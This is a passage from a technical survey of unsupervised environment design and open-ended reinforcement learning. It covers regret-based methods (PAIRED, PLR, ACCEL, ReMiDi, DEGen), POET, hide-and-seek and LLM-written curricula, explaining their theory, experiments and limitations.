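PAIRED is sensitive to how the adversary builds levels. When the adversary filled in the grid tile by tile, the longest mazes the learners solved had paths of about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 in the version Dennis and colleagues adopted. They suspected that an untrained adversary of this kind produced mostly impossible mazes, so both learners earned nothing and the adversary had no difference in reward to learn from.

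### When PAIRED reaches minimax regret

The second theorem shows that the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy if the protagonist, antagonist and adversary are at a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary *jointly* play a best response to the protagonist. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as one player, who picks both a level and a policy for it. This player and the protagonist are in a zero-sum game with regret as the payoff, so the minimax theorem applies.

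The joint best response is a separate condition because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one strategy at a time. If neither learner can open locked doors, the adversary gains nothing by adding one, because the antagonist would fail too, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to open them, because the adversary never adds any. The two could gain only by changing together. Training can stop at this equilibrium with the protagonist unable to solve a class of solvable levels.

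Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. They also tested two versions in which the antagonist's role could pass between learners, so the adversary had no fixed partner. Both versions transferred to the hard mazes better than domain randomisation and the worst-case adversary, but worse than the original.

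The theorem also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that it probably doesn't. The proof uses a game with a finite list of deterministic policies, whereas PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks that sample their actions. The objective is neither convex in the learner's weights nor concave in the adversary's, and the minimax theorem doesn't hold in general for such objectives.

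Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, that the adversary often settled on a narrow set of designs before training was complete. It receives a single reward after building an entire level, so it is hard to tell which of its many placements affected the reward. The two learners also keep changing, so a design that earned a high reward earlier may no longer do so.

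In a car-racing game, the adversary found tracks that suited the antagonist, and the protagonist fell behind. The adversary could then earn regret from increasingly simple tracks. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily. The antagonist's success guaranteed that the tracks were drivable, but not that the protagonist could learn from them in that order.

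Mediratta and colleagues modified PAIRED by rewarding the networks for keeping their choices varied and, in another change, by training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. They report that the modified versions matched or exceeded the leading methods in several environments, so at least part of PAIRED's trouble came from the training procedure rather than from regret as a goal.

### Replaying and editing levels

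Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) draws levels at random instead of training a generator. It scores each level by how much the learner might gain from more practice on it and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. At the start of each attempt, PLR either replays a level from the buffer or draws a new one. It can change the curriculum as soon as the scores change, whereas PAIRED's adversary has to learn to build different levels.

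The original PLR scored levels by the size of the learner's prediction errors and had no guarantee of robustness. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, introduced robust PLR, which scores levels by estimated regret instead. Robust PLR still scores newly drawn levels, but the learner trains only on levels replayed from the buffer.

The reason for training on fewer levels comes from a theorem. Suppose a fraction p of the training levels comes from a teacher that maximises regret, and the rest are random. At equilibrium, the learner's worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by up to

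2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the largest and smallest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent of the levels come from the regret teacher, the excess is at most 0.1. At 50 per cent the bound is 1, which is no guarantee at all, because regret can't exceed 1 in any case. Removing the random levels from training makes p equal to 1 and the excess zero. But the theorem assumes that the teacher really finds the levels with the highest regret, while a buffer holds only levels that random search has turned up, ranked by an estimate.

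Jiang and colleagues used two estimates. Both rely on the learner's *value estimate* V(s_t), its own prediction of the return still to come from its situation s_t at step t. The first is *positive value loss*:

(1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T} max( Σ_{k=t}^{T} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k , 0 )

Here T is the length of the attempt and δ_k is the surprise at step k, meaning the reward received plus the discounted value estimate of the next situation, minus the value estimate of the current one. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ controls how far ahead the sum extends. If both are 1, the inner sum is the return from step t onwards minus V(s_t). If the learner expected 0.3 and got 0.9, that step adds 0.6 to the outer sum. If it got 0 instead, the step adds nothing, because the formula counts negative differences as zero.

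The other estimate, *maximum Monte Carlo*, uses the best return the learner has ever achieved on the level, R_max:

(1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T} ( R_max − V(s_t) )

If the learner's highest return so far on a level (R_max) is 0.9 but it expects 0.3 on average, the score is 0.6. The score falls towards zero as the expected return rises towards 0.9. Because R_max comes from past episodes, this estimate depends less on the current policy than positive value loss does.

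In the mazes, an unsolvable level scores zero under either formula because the learner never earns or expects a reward there. Unfortunately, a solvable maze that the learner has never solved also scores zero. Both estimates pick out levels that the learner sometimes solves.

Jiang and colleagues trained each method ten times. After 250 million steps in the mazes, robust PLR did significantly better on the test mazes than the original PLR and domain randomisation. Both versions of PLR beat PAIRED well before 250 million steps, even when PAIRED had trained for 3 billion. The learners trained with robust PLR had picked up a strategy close to following the right-hand wall.

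In car racing, the researchers tested the learners on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. Robust PLR again beat the original PLR, although it made half as many updates. PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation. Adding a replay buffer to PAIRED improved its results, but they still fell short of domain randomisation. These results favour selecting levels by estimated regret over training an adversary to build them, at least where random draws turn up useful levels often enough.

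Unlike random search, ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues published in 2022, builds on the levels it has already found. It makes small random edits to levels in the buffer, as evolution did to the parasites in Hillis's sorting experiment. In a maze, an edit might add or remove a wall. If the edited level has a high estimated regret, it joins the buffer and can be edited again, so many small changes can add up to a level that a single random draw would almost never produce. Mediratta and colleagues describe a rapid rise in complexity and strong transfer to new levels, including in an environment where a two-legged robot walks over rough ground. Because the edits are random, ACCEL relies on useful changes being common enough to find.

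### When the largest regret can't fall any further

A generator can stop being useful even when it works as intended. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the learner, one with the goal on the left and the other with the goal on the right. Choosing correctly earns 1 and choosing wrongly earns −1. Someone who knew which maze it was would always earn 1. The learner can only guess, which averages 0, so its regret on both mazes is 1 and can't go lower.

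Suppose the generator can also pose ordinary mazes worth at most 0.9, so regret on them never exceeds 0.9, even for a learner that fails them all. The generator therefore keeps posing the two T-mazes, each half the time, though the learner has nothing left to learn from them. A learner that guesses in the T-mazes satisfies minimax regret equally well whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all, because its largest regret is the same. Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*.

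Their remedy is a stricter rule, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*. It works in stages:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game, and note which levels the generator poses at equilibrium.
2. Fix the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels, and remove the levels from the generator's choices.
3. Solve the regret game again on the remaining levels, changing the learner's behaviour only in situations that aren't yet fixed.
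4. Repeat until no levels remain.

In the example, the T-mazes drop out after the first stage, and the learner then trains on ordinary mazes while still guessing in the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues proved that the final policy keeps the original minimax regret guarantee and that no stage raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. But a later stage can't change choices fixed earlier, so the policy's worst-case regret on those levels may be higher than the minimum achievable on them alone.

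The ReMiDi algorithm approximates the procedure with several replay buffers. It runs robust PLR on one buffer for a fixed time, then starts another buffer and rejects levels the learner couldn't distinguish from earlier ones. A single network learns throughout, but it updates only on the parts of an attempt that earlier levels couldn't have produced.

One test was a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the learner can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for pulling that lever and −1 for any other. In the other levels the answer is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Random guessing on a hidden-answer level leaves a regret of about 19.7, which no policy can reduce, while regret on a visible-answer level is at most 2. Robust PLR, using exact regret as its score, trained almost entirely on hidden-answer levels. Its learner guessed as well as possible but failed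 when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's learner guessed equally well and pulled the correct lever whenever the answer was visible. ReMiDi also did better on ordinary mazes when the generator could pose T-mazes or blindfold the learner, although robust PLR's learners still solved many of the test mazes after training almost entirely blindfolded.

Beukman and colleagues built these environments to contain regret that can't be reduced, and they acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, where one policy can often do well on every level. Imperfect estimates of regret also help, since they make the generator less likely to keep choosing the same few levels. This is an awkward defence of existing methods, because it makes their errors part of the reason they work, and better estimates could bring the problem back. ReMiDi requires knowing which sequences of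 observations each set of levels can produce. The researchers could work this out exactly in their experiments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

### A version with a convergence proof

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR and ReMiDi all hold only if training reaches an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues changed the game so that they could prove something about the training itself. Their adversary doesn't build levels. It holds a probability y_i for each of N fixed levels, much as the learner held a weight for each action in Shah's proof. If x stands for the weights of the learner's network and s_i(x) for its regret on level i, the problem is

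min_x max_y Σ_i y_i s_i(x) + αH(y), where H(y) = −Σ_i y_i ln y_i

H is the *entropy* of the adversary's choices, which is largest when the levels are equally likely. α sets the size of the adversary's reward for spreading its choices. Suppose two levels have regrets of 0.7 and 0.2. When α is 0.5, the adversary's best reply is to pose the first level about 73 per cent of the time and the second about 27 per cent. When α is 0.1, its best reply is to pose the first level more than 99 per cent of the time.

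The entropy term gives the adversary exactly one best reply to any learner, and this reply shifts smoothly as the learner changes. Without it, a tiny change in the learner could send the adversary from one level to another. The algorithm also updates the adversary much faster than the learner, so that the adversary's probabilities stay close to the best reply. The proof further assumes that:

- the number of levels, the length of an attempt and the rewards are all finite;
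- the learner's network changes smoothly with its weights, and always gives every action at least some minimum probability;
- every level keeps at least some minimum probability.

Monette and colleagues then proved that at some point in the run the learner reaches an approximately *stationary* policy, where small changes to the network's weights barely affect its result against the adversary's best reply. The number of updates needed grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance can require 16 times as many.

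This result improves on guarantees that assume training reaches equilibrium, but it is weaker than minimax regret. A stationary policy may be only a local optimum, and a very different policy might have much lower regret. The theorem also applies to the best policy found during the run, which may not be the last one. The entropy term keeps some ordinary mazes in the mix, but it doesn't cure stagnation. As Beukman and colleagues point out about entropy bonuses in general, much of the generator's output still consists of levels from which the agent has nothing left to learn.

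Monette and colleagues tested a version that differs from the one in the proof. It uses a more elaborate learning algorithm and, in most experiments, keeps replacing low-scoring levels with new ones. In the standard mazes, where they could calculate exact regret, the regret version was clearly the most robust on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a more varied grid environment, their method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability instead of regret. With that change, the game is no longer zero-sum and the convergence proof doesn't apply.

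### Building the level as the learner explores

Replay and editing both need random draws to turn up something useful, and such draws can become rare in larger environments. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes the learner can walk around the door. Only a small share of mazes force it to fetch the key first, and it could learn to do so only from those.

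A trained generator could produce such mazes deliberately, but it would have the same problem as PAIRED's adversary, which gets a single reward at the end of a long construction. Mead and colleagues' method, DEGen, starts with an empty level and generates each part only when it comes into the learner's view. The generator's reward for each part is the estimated regret over the steps the learner takes before the next part appears. The generator therefore gets many small rewards tied to particular choices, and never has to learn from walls the learner didn't see.

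The method also uses a new estimate of regret, *maximised negative advantage*. Mead and colleagues argue that positive value loss rewards a generator for levels where the learner does better than expected, although learners tend to do worse than expected on hard levels. They also argue that maximum Monte Carlo can give a level a high score only after the learner has had at least one good result on it. In practice, both estimates favour levels that the learner usually solves.

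The new estimate is high when the learner reaches a promising position and then wastes it. Suppose a learner expects a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze. Its expectation rises to 0.8 when it finds the key, but it then gets lost and earns nothing. Ignoring discounts, the estimate takes the highest expectation along the way, 0.8, as a sign of what a better policy could have earned, and subtracts the actual return of zero to give a score of 0.8. The full formula averages such differences over different starting points and lengths. Positive value loss with γ and λ set to 1 would give this attempt a score of zero.

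An unsolvable maze could score highly if the learner misjudges how promising its position is. The method therefore gives a score of zero to any level the learner has never solved. This removes impossible levels, but also solvable ones that are still too hard for the learner.

Mead and colleagues ran each method eight times. In the standard mazes, DEGen was slower early on than the best replay methods but eventually did about as well as they did. It did far better than a generator that built the whole maze first. With keys and doors it beat every other method, and its lead grew when the training mazes went from 13 by 13 tiles to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. The new estimate also improved PLR and ACCEL, so DEGen's advantage over the older versions of those methods comes partly from better scoring.

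Training with DEGen takes about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL, and the comparisons give each method the same number of learner updates, not the same computing time. Mead and colleagues accept that replay may be the better choice for small environments. DEGen also requires an exact specification of which free parameters determine what the learner is about to see. This is simple to provide for a grid of tiles, but much harder for a three-dimensional game or a robot with a camera.

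## The case for environments and agents that grow more complex without end

A generator that searches for high-regret levels works within limits a developer has set, and training succeeds when one policy does well on every level within those limits. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and others who study *open-ended* algorithms instead want a system that keeps inventing problems and solving them, in an arms race that never settles. They care less about mastering a fixed set of levels than about producing levels whose solutions help with later ones.

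They call such intermediate solutions *stepping stones*, and argue that nobody can recognise them in advance. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, point out that microwave ovens came from radar research, and that computers depended on vacuum tubes, which nobody invented to improve the abacus. A search that kept only solutions closer to its target would discard such inventions. They therefore favour collecting solutions to many different problems and repeatedly trying each solution on the other problems. Their model is natural evolution, which has kept producing both problems, such as leaves high up in trees, and solutions, such as giraffes, for billions of years.

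Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that self-play doesn't go far enough because the game stays the same. They say the environment has to change too, since no amount of competition at Go will produce a program that can write poetry or invent mathematics.

### POET

POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. A short list of numbers specifies each course's stump height, gap width, step size and count, and ground roughness. A small neural network controls each walker's four joints and senses the terrain with ten rangefinders. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

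The program keeps a population of pairs, each made up of one course and one walker that trains on it. A run starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

1. **Training.** Every walker takes one training step on its own course. The program tries 512 small random changes to the network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well.
2. **Mutation.** At intervals, courses whose walkers score at least 200 produce altered copies, for example with stumps 0.2 units higher. Each copy starts with its parent's walker.
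3. **Minimal criterion.** The program keeps a new course only if that walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. A lower score means the course is too hard for now, and a higher one that it is too easy.
4. **Novelty ranking.** For each remaining course, the program finds the five most similar courses, past or present, and averages their distance from it. The courses with the largest averages go first.
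5. **Admission.** The program tries every walker in the population on the new course, gives the course the best of them, and applies the minimal criterion again. When the population is full, the oldest courses retire.
6. **Transfer.** At intervals, the program tries every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. A visitor that beats the resident walker replaces it.

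An earlier system by Brant and Stanley kept a maze only if some current solver could solve it. POET also admits courses that no walker can finish yet, as long as at least one walker makes a reasonable start.

In one case, transfer between courses produced a better flat-ground walker than training on flat ground alone. A walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. At iteration 400, that course produced a child course with small stumps, where the crouching walker kept stumbling. Over several hundred iterations, the walker on the new course learned to stand up and jump, and at iteration 1,175 it moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. After further training there, it scored 349. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off and trained the crouching walker for 3,000 iterations, it never stood up and reached only 309.

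In each run, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker succeeded. In three further runs without transfer, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

### Could ordinary training have solved the same courses?

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same algorithm. The best score on any of the five was 39.6, far below the 230 needed to count as solving a course. The walkers typically stopped at the first serious obstacle, because stopping avoids the 100-point penalty for falling.

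They then tried a hand-built curriculum that began with flat ground and raised the obstacle settings in small random steps towards those of the target course, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. They made five attempts at each of 18 target courses from three POET runs. The researchers grouped the courses by how many of three conditions each met: stumps at least 1.2 times as high, gaps at least twice as wide and ground at least 4.5 times as rough as in the standard version of the task. The curriculum often solved courses that met one condition but fell well short on those that met two or three.

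This is good evidence that a curriculum going directly from easy to hard can work poorly, but the comparison favours POET in two ways. The researchers picked the targets from courses that POET had created and solved itself, whereas the curriculum had to reach a course chosen for it. Each curriculum attempt also got only as much training as POET had spent on the target and its direct ancestors. That excluded the many other walkers POET had trained at the same time, without knowing which would turn out to matter. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

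### Enhanced POET and the count of new problems

The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, up to fixed maximum sizes, so it would eventually run out of new courses. The 2020 version generates the terrain with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the terrain can keep getting more intricate.

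Such terrain can't be compared using a short list of numbers, so Wang and colleagues needed a new measure of novelty. They rank all the walkers, past and present, by their scores on each course, after clipping very high and very low scores. Two courses are far apart if the walkers rank differently on them. For example, if three walkers have ranks of (−0.5, 0, 0.5) on one course and (0.5, 0, −0.5) on another, the distance between the courses is √2, or about 1.4. If a third course is rougher than the first but the walkers rank in the same order, its distance from the first is zero. The measure can be calculated without describing features such as stumps or gaps. On the old obstacle courses, it took 82 per cent more computation than the hand-made measure to reach the same variety and difficulty. A stricter test for transfers cut computation by about a fifth. Under this test, a walker from another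 course must beat the current walker's best recent score both before and after a training step.

Wang and colleagues measure whether a run keeps producing anything new by counting its *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every walker the run had produced so far, and if some walker later solved it. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In the enhanced version, it was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Because the enhanced version changed both the terrain and the algorithm, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers attribute the original's plateau to its limited terrain, and they expect the enhanced version to level off eventually too, because a walker of fixed shape can cross only some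 kinds of ground.

They also repeated the control experiments, with a second training algorithm and a curriculum that gradually raised flat ground into the target terrain. Both algorithms could solve courses from early in a run, but neither came close to POET on courses from the middle or end.

### Progress measured by the system's own products

The ANNECS count depends on the walkers it is meant to help assess. *Enhanced POET* reports that walkers tend to specialise in particular kinds of terrain. If each walker can cross only terrain much like its own, a slightly different course may be too hard for all of them at first and so count as new, even though one versatile walker would have crossed both the old course and the new one. The count could then rise as much because the walkers are specialised as because the algorithm is inventing new kinds of terrain. *Augmentative Topology Agents For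 Open-Ended Learning* (2022) nevertheless takes a rising count as a sign that an algorithm keeps producing novel and interesting environments.

The other weakness is that the original experiments never tested POET's walkers on courses from outside the run, whereas Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED's learners on mazes designed by a person. POET produces a collection of specialists, so there isn't even a single learner to test.

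Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that POET is little more than a random walk through problems. They reply that its walkers cross ground that resembles dried lava, brace themselves before landing from a great height, and have skills that no other method the researchers tried could teach from scratch. This is a fair answer to the charge of randomness, but it doesn't show that the skills are useful on terrain POET didn't make.

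### Hide-and-seek

Opponents can also keep giving a learner new problems. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a person alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and then there is nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the same board has kept people busy for centuries. Leibo and colleagues call a curriculum that arises from competition and cooperation an *autocurriculum*. Each player's solution changes the other players' situation and gives them a new problem. Leibo and colleagues claim only that the problems may grow more complex under certain conditions.

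The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). It put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with random walls, two ramps and up to nine boxes. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

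With self-play alone, strategies appeared in this order:

| Episodes so far (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 0 | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
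| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth, which they call box surfing, exploits an unrealistic quirk of the simulation. Players could move themselves even when they weren't on the ground, so a seeker could stand on a box, grip it and move both together. Competition pushes learners towards whatever wins in the simulator, including exploiting its mistakes, so some of the added complexity may be worthless anywhere else.

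With the default settings, a network of 1.6 million parameters needed 132 million episodes and 34 hours of training to reach the fourth stage of the sequence. Halving the number of examples per update barely changed the number of episodes needed, but runs with a quarter or an eighth as many examples never reached that stage. Fewer strategies appeared when the layout varied less between episodes.

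Baker and colleagues also tested the hide-and-seek agents on separate tasks, including navigation, construction and remembering objects that had gone out of sight. On several of these, the agents learned faster or reached better final performance than networks trained from scratch or pretrained by curiosity alone. The differences were modest, and the researchers suspect that the agents' skills had become too entangled to reuse easily in further training.

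### Tests on tasks from outside training

DeepMind's XLand varied both the worlds and the games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a three-dimensional space of generated landscapes and multiplayer games, in which populations of agents trained one generation after another. Each generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The researchers compared generations by the spread of their scores over an evaluation set, so that a good average would not obscure bad failures on some tasks. The final agents failed completely on only a small share of held-out tasks, and the researchers consider those tasks impossible for people too. DeepMind's AdA (2023) used a curriculum of tasks at the edge of the agents' ability to train them to work out an unfamiliar task of this kind within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players did. Unlike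 POET, both projects tested agents on new tasks, but in the same simulated world used for training.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which combines an evolving set of opponents with regret-based replay of levels. Each past opponent has its own buffer of levels on which the learner shows high regret against that opponent. This matters because the hardest opponent and the hardest level, each judged separately, may not form the hardest combination. Samvelyan tested the learners on human-designed laser-tag levels and copies of Formula One tracks, including against specialists trained directly on the level or track being tested.

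### Environments written as code

Every generator described so far works within a form that a developer chose, such as a grid of tiles or the outline of the ground. A generator that writes programs can also change the rules. OMNI-EPIC (Maxence Faldor, Clune and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write new environments as code, guided by a model of what people find interesting. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), two of whom worked on OMNI-EPIC, accept in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* that this approach produces problems that are individually novel and learnable. But they argue that unrelated problems won't get a learner far in a complex world, where each skill depends on earlier ones.

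Dreaming in Code trains a player for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, craft tools and descend through increasingly dangerous floors. In each cycle, the system picks a parent level that the player solves at least half the time and whose existing offspring, if it has any, are all still too hard. It gives a language model the parent's description and the player's success rates on the parent and in the real game. The model describes a new level in words, then writes the code. The new level might start the player with iron, put a workbench nearby or weaken an enemy, and later levels can remove such help. The system discards levels whose code crashes in a short trial run. At least a fifth of training takes place in the real game.

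Each level has its own goal, and reaching it earns a bonus of at least twice the player's recent average return in the real game. Without the bonus, the player would pursue the game's easy early rewards instead of the goal, and the language model would wrongly treat the level as too hard.

After 2 billion steps, the player's average return on 1,024 unseen worlds was 48.55. The best of the other methods reached 41.59, and that was ordinary training with no curriculum at all. The gap was wider on some of the skills that come late in the game:

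| Achievement | Dreaming in Code | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

Mitsides and colleagues then removed parts of the system. When the language model got no information about the player or the parent level, the return fell to 41.12, no better than ordinary training. When it could set goals but not change the worlds, the return was 42.82. When parents were picked at random, the return was still 46.44, but the success rates against the gnomes fell below 1 per cent. This last result supports the idea of stepping stones, since the choice of parent barely changed the average return but greatly affected how far the player got.

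The rival curricula, however, could choose only the random seeds that lay out the terrain, while Dreaming in Code could change starting equipment and combat rules. The comparison also counts game steps but not the computation used to run a language model with 235 billion parameters. Dreaming in Code also works within a single fixed game, whose engine limits what it can generate. It uses POET's method to pursue the kind of preset target that POET was meant to do without.

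### COvolve and the problem of forgetting

A learner that keeps moving on to new levels may lose the ability to solve old ones. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by keeping the old policies. A language model, GPT-5.2, writes both the levels and the policies as Python programs. In each round, it writes several variants of the current policy, and the system keeps the one that does best on the newest level. The system then runs every policy on every level 100 times and uses the success rates to compute the equilibrium mix of policies, as in the double oracle algorithm. Finally, the language model writes several new levels, and the system keeps the one on which this mix does worst.

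Suppose the older of two policies succeeds 90 per cent of the time on an old level and 10 per cent on a new one, while the newer policy succeeds 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The newer policy alone has a worst result of 20 per cent. Picking the older one 43 per cent of the time and the newer one otherwise raises the worst result to 50 per cent, but keeps only part of the older policy's skill. Because the mix picks a policy before each attempt without looking at the level, it fails half the time on the old level, where the older policy alone would fail only 10 per cent of the time.

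COvolve's levels included mazes with chains of locked doors, cluttered open spaces, and streets in the CARLA driving simulator with increasingly reckless traffic. Across all the levels a run produced, the mix generally beat the latest policy on its own, except in the mazes, where the latest policy was the best single policy on average. The language model failed when Sygkounas and colleagues asked it to write a policy for the hardest level without first working through the earlier levels, much as direct training had failed on POET's courses. The main results come from one run, with a second as a check. The researchers didn't average the two, because each run was tested on the levels it produced.

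The adversary searches for levels with low success rather than high regret, so an impossible level would fully meet its objective. To rule such levels out, the researchers hand-wrote checks for each domain, such as a search for a maze route that collects the keys in a workable order. Any new kind of environment would need its own checks.

Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies on outside benchmarks. The mix and the latest policy alone both succeeded every time on three standard mazes. These mazes have at most one locked door and are much simpler than those COvolve built. They are also public, so GPT-5.2's training data may have included them or programs that solve them. In a CARLA town not used in training, the mix scored 0.71 and the latest policy 0.62, a small difference for two runs whose results varied by 0.05 to 0.09.

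## The case for training on what can be learned rather than on what is hardest

COvolve looks for the levels on which its policies do worst, so its developers had to write checks to exclude impossible ones. But even a solvable level can be useless for training. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and the learner fails it a thousand times in a row. Every attempt gets the same reward, so the training algorithm has no basis for favoring any action. The same is true of a maze that the learner always solves. On this view, a generator should look for levels that the learner sometimes fails and sometimes solves, rather than the hardest ones.

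### Goals of intermediate difficulty

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. The robot had to reach a given point and earned a reward only on arrival. A goal counted as intermediate in difficulty if the current policy reached it in 10 to 90 per cent of attempts. Below 10 per cent, the robot would get too little reward to learn from, and without an upper limit it might keep practising goals it had already mastered. Results were much the same with any lower limit up to 25 per cent and any upper limit from 75 per cent.

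One neural network generated the goals. A second learned to distinguish goals of intermediate difficulty from all others, and its output was used to train the first. One-third of the practice goals came from earlier rounds, so that the robot didn't forget how to reach them. As the robot improved, the new goals moved further along the maze.

Only about 20 per cent of the practice goals were of intermediate difficulty at any time, but the robot still learned faster than one that practised on random goals, many of which were out of its reach. Rewarding the robot for being close to the goal didn't help, because it learned to stand still. The researchers also tried drawing random goals and keeping only the intermediate ones. This took vastly more attempts and did only slightly better, so the network that proposed goals wasn't limiting the robot's learning much.

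The method assumes that practising one goal lets the robot occasionally reach nearby goals. If this were false, the method would run out of intermediate goals before covering the maze.

### Where p(1 − p) comes from

A band from 10 to 90 per cent treats a goal reached 15 per cent of the time like one reached half the time. Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derived a score that ranks them. In their simplest case, the learner makes a single choice between two actions. The first succeeds with probability p\*, and the second never succeeds. If the learner picks the first with probability q, its success rate p is q × p\*. It has one adjustable weight per action and learns by REINFORCE, an early and simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. The calculation goes as follows:

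1. After a failure the reward is 0, and REINFORCE leaves the weights unchanged.
2. After a success the reward is 1. REINFORCE raises the first action's weight by η(1 − q) and lowers the second's by the same amount, where η is a fixed number that sets the size of the updates.
3. The weights have then moved a total of 2η(1 − q) towards those of the best policy.
4. Successes happen with probability p, and q equals p/p\*, so the expected movement per attempt is 2ηp(1 − p/p\*).

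If the best policy always succeeds, p\* is 1, and the expected movement is 2η times p(1 − p), the learnability. With η at 0.1, it takes these values:

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.018 |

Success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 get the same score because the size of each update offsets how often successes occur. Each success moves the weights by 0.18 when the success rate is 0.1, but by only 0.02 when it is 0.9.

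Learnability is therefore proportional to expected improvement if each attempt is a single choice of this kind, the learner uses REINFORCE, the best policy always succeeds, and practice on one task has no effect on any other. The last condition is the most awkward, because a curriculum is supposed to make practice on one level help with the next. The condition on the best policy also matters. If even the best policy succeeds only half the time, as in a bet on a coin toss, a learner that already succeeds half the time can't improve, yet p(1 − p) gives the task the highest possible score. Since the best policy's success rate, p\*, is usually unknown, Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, and they acknowledge that this could lead to poor choices of task when p\* is below one half for every task.

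They tested the score on fixed pools of tasks. One pool had 100 tasks in which the learner steers a point through a gate, and another had 24,000 puzzles in which it turns one grid pattern into another. After a million training steps, the average success rates were:

| Tasks the generator favours | Gate | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| High p(1 − p) | 84% | 76% |
| No preference | 36% | 64% |
| High success rate | 50% | 11% |
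| Low success rate | 1% | 1% |

Favouring the hardest tasks was far worse than choosing at random, but the case against the regret methods is weaker. Measuring success rates took so many extra attempts that the method in the first row used 17 million steps in total on the gate tasks and 34 million on the puzzles. A version that needed fewer steps replaced the measured success rates with the learner's value estimates. It scored 71 per cent on both pools, against 69 and 70 per cent for an adapted version of Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), which is no real difference given the spread between runs.

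### What the regret estimates pick out

PLR and ACCEL are meant to choose levels with high regret, but they have to estimate it. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked which levels the two usual estimates, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, select. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates to a goal using laser distance readings. They ran the best policy from a set of PLR runs on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from near 0 to near 1. They then ran the policy on these levels again and compared each estimate with the success rate and the learnability.

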